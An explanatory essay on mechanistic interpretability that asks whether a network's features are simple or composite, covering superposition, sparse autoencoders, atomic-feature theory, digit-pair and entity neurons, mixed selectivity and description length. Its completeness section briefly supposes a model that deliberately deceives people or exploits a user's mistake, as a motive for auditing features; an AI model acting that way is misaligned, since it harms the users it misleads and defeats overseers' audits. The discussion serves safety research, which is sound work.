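# Simple or Composite Features: The Unit of Analysis in Interpretability

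## Features, superposition, and what makes a feature simple or composite

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. There are too many numbers to follow one at a time, so researchers break the network's internal activity into pieces that each have their own meaning, called features. For example, they have reported features for "Arabic script" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" in language models. There is much less agreement on what distinguishes one feature from several that occur together. A network that processes a picture of a blue square may represent one thing, "blue square", or two, "blue" and "square", and the correct explanation of the network depends on which it is.

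### Activations, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. If an activation has 512 numbers, it can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is an arrow from the origin, and it describes a pattern across the entries, such as one going up while another goes down by half as much. A neuron is one entry in the list, so it corresponds to the direction with a 1 in that entry and zeros everywhere else.

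The dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how far an activation points along a direction. A network's weights perform this operation, so the next layer can read a property stored along a direction in a single step. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason to expect networks to store information along directions. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) recounts the best-known early evidence, which comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands close to the vector for "queen", as if there were a gender direction in the space.

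A feature, then, is a property of the input that a network represents, and the usual assumption ties each feature to a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is a number for how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant baseline. For the blue square, the values for "blue" and "square" might both be 1 and all the others 0, which gives x = b + d(blue) + d(square). Only the last step, from features to activation, is linear. Recognising blue or square from raw pixels can take as much nonlinear computation as the network has layers for.

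Lewis Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version is that many features correspond to directions, which he thinks the evidence supports well. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them do, which he calls much more speculative. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), comes to a similar view. Support for the weak version comes from linear probes (classifiers that read a property off activations with a single direction) and from experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The strong version now has a fair number of counterexamples. Most of the dispute over simple and composite features remains even if the equation is accepted, because the equation does not restrict what a dᵢ may stand for. *Relational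 Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) also states the hypothesis as a weighted sum of feature vectors, and any property could have its own vector.

### Why single neurons failed as units

The neuron was the first candidate for the unit of analysis, and it sometimes works. The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves and little else. But it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. An explanation that relies on such a neuron doesn't show which of those things mattered.

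Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more nearly perpendicular ones when n is large. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a toy network that had to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

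Superposition in the pentagon causes errors called interference. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so if the arrows have length 1 and one feature is fully active, a reading along either neighbouring arrow gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though that arrow's feature is absent. The toy network could remove this error by subtracting a small constant from every reading and then setting negative results to zero (the ReLU function). This works when one feature is active, but not when two are active and a third arrow lies between theirs. The reading for the absent middle feature is then 0.62, while the reading for each active feature is only 0.19, because their arrows point largely away from each other. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so that such collisions are rare.

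If a network has more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which a network with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which points to a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training will favour the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues accordingly still list superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, which seems right, although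 most methods in the field assume it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along directions that are not neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has one hidden layer, which is usually many times wider than the activation. Each hidden unit is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. For every activation x, the encoder first computes how active each latent is:

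fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU again turns negative values into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active latents:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

This is the right-hand side of the linear representation hypothesis, now with numbers that a computer can learn. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the division of labour briefly: fᵢ(x) measures how much the network uses a unit on a given input, and dᵢ specifies what the unit represents. Training adjusts the weights, the constants and the directions to make the following loss small on average:

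L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activities multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, as Grindrod points out, the wide hidden layer could copy its input, and nobody would learn anything from the result. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, but that number does not change when an activity changes slightly. It therefore provides no gradient for training, so researchers use the sum instead. An autoencoder could then halve every fᵢ and double the length of every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at 1.

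Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its twenty strongest examples, and it appeared in just one of them, so anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

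The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the loss contains only reconstruction and sparsity, with no term for meaning or for how the rest of the network uses a direction. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and it may be the wrong size. The sparsity penalty can itself favour composites. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes autoencoders that use fewer active latents by storing "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

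### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature and are not fully happy with any of them. The first defines a feature as any function of the input. They consider this too broad because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" seems to be a mixture of features, and a definition should distinguish the two. The second defines a feature as a property that humans can understand. This is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure for which chemists have no concept yet. The third defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with this definition in mind, but they admit that it is slightly circular and warn against settling on a definition too early.

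The remark about "cat + car" doesn't rule out all composites. The sum of "cat" and "car" is high when either is present, much like the InceptionV1 neuron, whereas "blue square" requires both of its parts at once, in the same object. Rejecting mixtures like "cat + car" therefore leaves open whether conjunctions like "blue square" are features. The third definition leaves this open too, since a very large network would have neurons to spare and might well dedicate one to "blue square".

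Some terms help here. A simple feature has no other features as constituents; "atomic" and "irreducible" mean the same. A composite feature does have other features as constituents, and it can have them in two ways. In a conjunctive feature the constituents all hold of the same thing, as in "blue and square". In a structural feature they hold of different parts or roles, and their arrangement matters, as in "a blue square left of a red circle". Swap the two colours and the constituents are the same, but the feature is a different one. (Philosophers, who have argued about such properties for decades, like the example of being a methane molecule.)

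Suppose a network is given pictures that each show one object, which is red, blue or green and is a square, a circle or a triangle. Either of two lists of features can describe these pictures completely.

| | Simple inventory | Conjunctive inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Features | red, blue, green, square, circle, triangle | red square, red circle, red triangle, blue square, and so on |
| Number of features | 6 | 9 |
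| Active on each picture | 2 | 1 |
| Activation for a blue square | b + d(blue) + d(square) | b + d(blue square) |

If the direction for "blue square" is exactly the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square", and likewise for the other eight pairs, then both inventories reproduce every activation perfectly, and the choice between them is only a matter of description. Neither the linear representation hypothesis nor any measure of reconstruction error favors one over the other. But the network might also add a third direction that appears only when blue and square occur together. The six simple directions would then fail to account for part of the activation, so the simple inventory would miss a fact about the network.

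### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples of interpretability researchers using it, sometimes within one paper, both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a dog's snout. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count four uses just for things inside the network (neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes), and they take this variety to reflect real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

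In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing the distinction between the vehicle and the content of a representation from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, here an activation pattern. The content is what the vehicle represents, here a property of the input. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

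A feature's vehicle and its content need not both be simple. Grindrod describes a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude; when researchers pushed the model's activations hard along the latent's direction, the model talked only about the bridge. The vehicle is a single direction, but the content presumably combines being a bridge, being red and being in San Francisco. The Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues is closer to the reverse case. "Arabic script" has no obvious constituents, yet several latents together represent it. One of them fires on the prefix "al-", where the main latent does not fire, and another fires on the first half of characters that the model's tokenizer splits in two. Even the main latent is not simple when described in terms of neurons, because its direction has sizeable entries for 27 of them.

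A feature can therefore be simple in two senses. Its content is simple if the property it represents has no other represented properties as constituents. Its vehicle, the activation pattern, is simple if it doesn't consist of other patterns that represent something by themselves. If a network stores "blue square" as the sum of a vector for "blue" and a vector for "square", both the content and the vehicle are composite. If "blue square" has its own vector instead, the content is still composite but the vehicle is simple. A claim that a feature is simple or irreducible should specify which sense is meant, but claims in the literature often don't.

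Some researchers look for simple features because they think a network builds its composites from irreducible parts, which a good tool should recover. *MetaSAEs* (2026), for example, trains sparse autoencoders to make their latents "more atomic". Others accept composites such as "blue square" or "Einstein" as units, because a network may use the whole in ways that the parts do not predict. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) lends this view some support by noting that the joint effect of several features need not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that sparse autoencoders do not produce a unique decomposition. For this reason, a third group would judge a set of features by what it helps them explain, predict or control.

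## The case for simple, irreducible features

Some researchers make irreducibility part of the definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". They compare these units to the cells of an organism. If a network builds "blue square" from "blue" and "square", then "blue square" isn't a feature by this definition, however often the two occur together, and a researcher who lists it as one needs to break it down further.

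### From "true features" to atomic features

By 2022 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to separate features in superposition. Bricken and colleagues, who used the method in 2023, thought it natural that a "basic set" of meaningful directions exists, from which a network builds more complex ones. But their features kept splitting as they enlarged the dictionary. They found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) with 512 latents, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return less specific versions that cover roughly the same concepts.

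In the same paper, though, they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, and they allowed that the "correct number" of features may not be a well-posed question. Another complication for the conjecture is that larger dictionaries gave more specific latents, which aren't always simpler. One dictionary had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, so a "true feature" might turn out to be a conjunction of a word and a subject.

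The aim persisted in 2025 and 2026, usually under the name "atomicity". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites proposals from 2024 and 2025 to judge dictionaries by criteria such as atomicity, uniqueness and completeness. Its own goal is a set of "atomic interpretable units" in which latents and concepts match one to one. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) is more cautious and treats the existence of directions for single atomic concepts as a hypothesis. It cites as evidence that sparse autoencoders outperform older methods of finding directions and that people can interpret surprisingly many of the results.

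The most ambitious recent version of this case is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with M feature directions of which at most K are active on any one input. They prove that this decomposition is nearly forced if the features occur in varied enough combinations. No other dictionary can reproduce the representations with fewer than K active features per input, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K on some inputs.

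According to a second theorem, dictionaries that are too small, as they usually are in practice, should recover the most common atomic features first and add rarer ones as they grow, provided the level of sparsity is right. Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure toward atomic features with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk and needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe it. The person now has as many words as if they had used "tree" and "sidewalk", and needs two words instead of one to describe a lone tree.

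If this is right, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4K dictionary had a match in all five larger ones. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, 26–59% of the features matched between any two autoencoders, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. They also found broad features that disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, which the theory predicts but simple splitting does not.

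This is good evidence that many latents are stable, which had been in doubt after experiments that swapped latents between dictionaries or broke them into smaller ones. It's weaker evidence that the stable latents are simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only learns to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Peng and colleagues accept the same limit. A composite of two such features could therefore reappear at every dictionary size and look exactly like an irreducible feature.

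"Simple" might only mean "simple to us". English has a word for blue but none for blue squares, and a network might divide things differently. Bereska and Gavves answer that the definition shouldn't mention people. They cite adversarial examples, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier go wrong, as a sign that networks may rely on patterns that aren't meaningful to us. Peng and colleagues' atoms don't depend on human concepts either, since the theorem defines them by how few directions and how few active features a description needs.

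This answer works for a feature's vehicle but not for its content. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, Peng and colleagues list "mentions Novak Djokovic" and "discusses tennis" as separate features. Being Djokovic presumably involves being a tennis player, so the first feature's content is composite, but the feature still counts as an atom if it has its own direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* concedes more to the objection and calls a unit atomic only relative to a chosen way of explaining the model. Either way, if the network's irreducible units are not ones people understand, a short list of them may be of little use to a reader.

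### Economy

Suppose objects have ten attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and each attribute has ten possible values. A list of simple features needs 100 entries. A list of full conjunctions, with one entry for every possible object, needs ten billion (10¹⁰). An eleventh attribute adds ten entries to the list of simple features but makes the list of conjunctions ten times as long.

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that composition lets researchers understand a network through a number of features that grows linearly, even though the space of possible activations grows exponentially. Bricken and colleagues saw no other way to search such a space or even list its contents.

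The saving depends on the attributes varying freely. If only 50 of the ten billion kinds of object ever occurred, a list of 50 conjunctions would be shorter than one of 100 simple features. The saving also depends on what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, which means that each feature can be understood without knowing the values of the others. If "blue" meant something different in every shape, the list would need an entry for each meaning.

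Even when both conditions hold, the argument shows that simple features describe the objects compactly, not that the network uses them. Olah describes a network with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed, because it could add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, yet he doesn't think this network has a "red" feature. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a probe can find a "dog head" in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes (Olah, 2023, *Interpretability Dreams*).

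A network can save neurons without using simple features. Thirty-four on-off neurons have about 17 billion patterns, enough to give each of the ten billion objects its own. Olah discusses a small code of this kind and points out that a linear probe generally can't pick out a colour or a shape from it. It would also be much harder for later layers to extract anything useful.

The uniqueness theorem narrows the gap between description and use only under its own conditions. If "blue" and "square" vary in strength independently, the activations for blue squares spread over a plane, and the conjunctive list fails because a single "blue square" direction covers only a line in that plane. If the features are only on or off, every blue square gives the same activation and the conjunctive list works perfectly. The theorem also requires every set of K features to occur together. Red and blue never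 do if each object has one colour, so the theorem doesn't cover the ten attributes as they stand.

A perfect reconstruction also doesn't show what later layers do with a direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a feature as recovered when a latent points in nearly the right direction, and don't routinely test each feature's causal effect.

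### Generalisation

Networks have to cope with inputs that they never met in training, and this gives them a reason of their own to store features separately. Take a network that has seen blue circles and red squares but no blue squares. If it stores colour and shape separately, a later neuron with weights w reads the new activation as

w · x = w · b + w · d(blue) + w · d(square)

Training a network on blue circles and red squares shapes its responses to blue and to square, which it can combine when it first encounters a blue square. If "blue square" instead has its own unrelated direction, training gives the network no basis for responding to it.

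If a response to the ten attributes adds up one contribution per attribute, it has 91 free numbers, one for the baseline and nine for each attribute. Measuring the response to 91 well-chosen objects is therefore enough to determine it for all ten billion. Elhage and colleagues count this kind of generalisation among the benefits of representing features as directions.

This is a better argument than economy because it concerns the network and not just the person describing it. If the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square", that sum explains why the network handles the new pair. Somebody who prefers conjunctions could reply that the direction just happens to equal the sum, but then their list of conjunctions records that the network handles the pair without explaining why.

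However, the argument holds only if the network succeeds on pairs it wasn't trained on, which researchers have to test by holding some pairs back, and if the right response to a pair follows from the responses to its parts. Bricken and colleagues discuss a case where the second condition fails. A model that represents "the" and "physics text" separately can only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. To predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics more sharply than this sum allows, it needs a separate feature for the combination. They suspect that the sparsity penalty may exaggerate the number of such features, but they think the model has at least some of them. A network could well use both kinds of feature, with composites for the cases where adding the effects of simple features isn't enough.

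### Mechanism

Interpretability researchers also want to know how one feature leads to another. A circuit is their term for a group of features and the weights that connect them. Elhage and colleagues argue that a weight usually makes sense only if the two features it connects do too.

Suppose a captioning network raises the probability of the word "blue" whenever an image contains something blue. A researcher can describe this with one connection if the features are simple, but needs a billion if they are full conjunctions, one for every kind of blue object. The researcher also couldn't tell from that list why all the connections do the same thing.

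The short statement is true only if "blue" has the same effect whatever else is active. Researchers can test this by removing the feature's direction from the activations in many contexts. Bricken and colleagues did so with their Arabic-script latent and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic script whether the latent had been strongly or moderately active. The model improved only at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The economy argument lacks this sort of evidence. But their model was an unusually favourable case because it had a single layer, in which features affect the output almost linearly.

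A mechanism that can be described in a single statement also doesn't have to use simple features. Olah describes families of neurons that differ in only one variable, such as orientation or hue, and whose circuits vary in the same regular way. Some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y". A researcher can describe the whole family in one sentence, with X and Y as variables, even though the network has a separate neuron for each combination. That sentence shows that the network is regular, but to show that it has a feature for the language alone, a researcher would have to find a direction for the language that later layers use across many tokens.

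### Completeness

The most ambitious argument for simple, irreducible features concerns safety. Developers would like to know that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, but no number of good answers in testing can establish this. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a complete list of features would help, because an auditor could then make claims about all of the network's basic units, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Olah later called the idea "vague" and "highly speculative", and presented it as a direction for research.

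Auditing a model from a list of its features is practical only if the features are simple. An auditor can go through 100 features, but not ten billion conjunctions of them. A list of only the conjunctions seen so far would miss any that first appear after release, whereas a list of simple features would cover them as long as it includes all their parts.

So the list must be finite and leave out nothing that matters. A finite list requires the decomposition to stop somewhere, though some philosophers doubt that there has to be a lowest level. Current dictionaries are also incomplete. Bricken and colleagues measured how much of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The figure was 79% for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% for one of 131,072. The larger figure is impressive for a description of the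 model's ordinary behaviour, but an auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour can't ignore the remaining 5.5%.

The latents that a dictionary does contain can also be hard to check. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compared hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the latents with the largest share of the activity were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so an audit would be least reliable for those latents.

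A complete list of features wouldn't show how they interact. To correct a user's mistake, a model needs to represent both what is true and what the user believes, and it could use the same two features to exploit the mistake. Checking each feature separately wouldn't show which it was doing. Defenders of simple features acknowledge this limit. Bricken and colleagues describe the goal as understanding each component "and how they interact", and Elhage and colleagues claim only that listing the features is a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist.

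How much the list helps depends on how many features interact at once. The ten attributes give 4,500 pairs of values from different attributes and 120,000 triples, which an auditor with good tools could check. But if the network's behaviour can depend on all ten attributes jointly, in ways that no smaller group predicts, the auditor would again have to check ten billion cases.

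## The case for composite and conjunctive features

The case for composite features starts where the case for simple ones is weakest, in behaviour that depends on several features jointly. Defenders of composite features can accept that networks represent "blue" and "square". They claim that a network may also treat "blue square" as a unit, with effects that differ from the sum of the effects of "blue" and "square".

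### Effects that don't add up

Let a be 1 if an object is blue and 0 if it isn't, and let b be 1 if the object is square and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a later layer has to compute the "exclusive or" (XOR) of a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of the two properties is present and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | ab | a + b | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
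| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A linear readout of a and b has the form w₀ + w₁a + w₂b. Getting the first three rows right requires w₀ = 0 and w₁ = w₂ = 1, which gives 2 for a blue square instead of 0. Applying a threshold doesn't help. For any weights, the readouts for the first and last rows have the same sum as those for the middle two, so the middle two can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. If all four cases are equally common, the linear readout with the smallest squared error is 0.5 on every input, so it ignores a and b. Adding a unit for the conjunction ab solves the problem, because XOR = a + b − 2ab.

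XOR is an extreme case, but any response r to two on-off properties has the form r₀ + αa + βb + γab, where

γ = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

The two simple features predict the response completely if γ is zero; otherwise, the combination has an effect of its own. Researchers can measure γ by comparing a network's response to the pair with its responses to each part alone and to neither. In the earlier example of the word "the" in a physics text, γ is probably not zero.

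This argument shows that the network needs some unit that isn't a weighted sum of the simple features, but it doesn't prove that this unit represents "blue and square". XOR also equals 2(a or b) − a − b, so a unit for "blue or square" would work just as well. A single neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) would be active only for blue squares, so one conjunction is easy to build, though this doesn't show how many neurons a network needs to compute many conjunctions at once. We would have to examine trained networks to find out whether they build conjunctions.

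### Pairs of digits

Some of the clearest evidence for composite and conjunctive features comes from how a language model does addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million sparsely active features, and traced how these features affected each other on individual prompts.

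Researchers found two parallel paths on the prompt "36+59=". In the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other path, which dealt only with final digits, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, written "_6 + _9", activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

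The "_6 + _9" feature is a conjunction that the model can't easily do without, for the same reason a linear readout can't compute XOR. Consider a neuron that adds one contribution for each number's final digit and fires if the total is positive. Suppose it fires for 6+9 and for 7+8, which both end in 5. The totals for 6+8 and 7+9 use the same four contributions, so at least one must be positive too, and the neuron also fires for a sum ending in 4 or 6. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for pairs of digits can supply.

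The same feature was active in many texts that contain no addition sign. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if it now added 9 and 9. The text still contained 36, so the change came from the conjunctive features. Their direct effect on the output was weak, and most of their influence passed through the features for the sum.

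That is strong evidence for one conjunction in one model. It doesn't show how common such features are, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Other models may also add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much like turning the hands of a clock. This account has no separate entry for each pair of digits. But adding angles still requires products, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, so the two numbers still interact, even if "_6 + _9" doesn't describe the interaction correctly.

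### Names

People far outnumber the hundred possible pairs of final digits, and a language model usually receives a person's name as several tokens. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, each of which the basketball player shares with many other people. If each token contributed half of the association with basketball, Michael Smith and Keith Jordan would each get half of it too. The model has to link basketball to the pair of tokens, so people's names are a natural place to look for conjunctive features.

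In 2023, researchers who traced this step for athletes found that a model's first few layers combine the tokens of a name into one representation, from which a linear probe can read the athlete's sport. They couldn't attribute the combining to particular neurons or even to a single layer, so they knew the conjunction was there but not how the network computed it.

More recent work has found single neurons that act as an access point to a name. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", after the old idea in neuroscience that one neuron might stand for a person's grandmother. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. For each entity, they picked the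 neuron with the strongest and steadiest activity across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the chosen neurons were in the first six.

To test whether the model used these neurons, Yona and colleagues reversed the sign of a neuron's activity and amplified it. At three times the original strength, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed this kind of test. In the opposite experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activation of all entities, and switched on the original entity's neuron. On questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

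One neuron can often retrieve several facts about a person, and it usually still works when the name is misspelled. Nobody trained a sparse autoencoder to find it, so the tool can't have created the composite, as it may have done with latents such as "Einstein". However, the results were much weaker in models from other families, and Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the injected activity separately for each entity, which inflates the 63.3% figure.

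It is also unclear whether all these neurons are conjunctions. The selection method favors neurons with steady activity across prompts about one entity, but it doesn't compare names that share a token. The results list the same neuron for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and another for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". Those two neurons may respond only to the last word. Calculating γ for each neuron, using names that share only the first word or only the last, would show whether they do.

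### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have a general argument for why conjunctive neurons are useful to a brain, or to any network with simple readouts. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and control, respond to combinations of variables, such as what an animal sees and how it must respond. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" in 2013 for neurons recorded during a complex task. The property matters mainly when the mixing is nonlinear, meaning that the response to a combination isn't a weighted sum of the responses to its parts.

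They analyzed the dimensionality of the neurons' joint activity, which is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify all the activity patterns. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* recounts that they recorded from monkeys doing a memory task and showed that dimensionality is higher when neurons mix conditions nonlinearly than when each responds to a single condition or to a linear mixture.

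In the blue squares example, two neurons that respond to a and b place the four possible cases at the corners of a flat square. Adding a third neuron that responds to a + b leaves the cases in a plane, because its activity is the sum of the other two. If the third neuron responds to ab instead, it lifts one corner out of the plane. The four cases then form a pyramid with a triangular base, and a flat cut can separate any group of corners from the rest.

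Two on-off properties, a and b, give four cases, and there are 16 ways to sort these into "yes" and "no". A linear classifier can carry out 14 of them from a and b alone (all but XOR and its opposite) and all 16 if it also has the conjunction ab. With three properties, a linear classifier can carry out 104 of the 256 possible sortings from the simple features, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536. Adding a unit for every conjunction makes all of them possible. The simple properties also stay readable. One advantage of nonlinear mixing, according to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, is that downstream neurons can read one variable with little interference from the others.

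With this flexibility, the network loses some of the generalisation that simple features provide. When ab is available, a readout's responses to three of the four cases no longer determine its response to the fourth, so the network has to learn the fourth from examples.

It is less clear how far real brains follow this scheme. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two images in sequence and had to look at them again after a one-second delay. Models in which neurons receive fixed random inputs explained only part of the mixed selectivity in the data. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* casts more doubt on the scheme, reporting only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas.

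Even where mixed selectivity is common, it supports composite features less directly than it may seem to. Suppose a stands for "blue" and b for "square". A neuron that responds with 0.7a − 0.4b + 1.3ab lifts the fourth corner, where both are present, out of the plane of the other three. A pure "blue square" neuron does the same, but the mixed neuron has no obvious meaning. A network may therefore gain from nonlinear mixtures without having any neuron that means "blue square".

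### When a combination earns its own entry

A good reply to the objection that there are too many composite features is that a combination belongs on the list only when it makes the whole description shorter, and very few combinations do. The ten attributes in the economy argument already gave ten billion combinations, and without this rule it's hard to say why a list that includes "blue square" should exclude "blue square on a Tuesday".

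Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, show how to do this calculation. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit how active it is, which takes B bits, and which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits. With L₀ active latents, this gives an upper bound:

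description length ≲ L₀ (B + log₂ D)

Their example is a dictionary of 25,000 latents for the language model GPT-2, with 65 active at a time and 7 bits to record each active latent's value. Describing an activation this way takes about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending its 768 numbers directly.

Adding an entry for two latents that are often active together saves one activity and one label, or about 21.6 bits, each time the entry replaces the pair. But the decoder must then contain one more direction, which takes 5,376 bits if each of its 768 numbers takes 7 bits, and every other label becomes slightly longer, which adds roughly 0.004 bits per token. The entry can reduce the total number of bits only if the pair occurs more than about once in 5,800 tokens. For a pair well above that rate, the savings offset the bits used for the new direction after about 250 uses.

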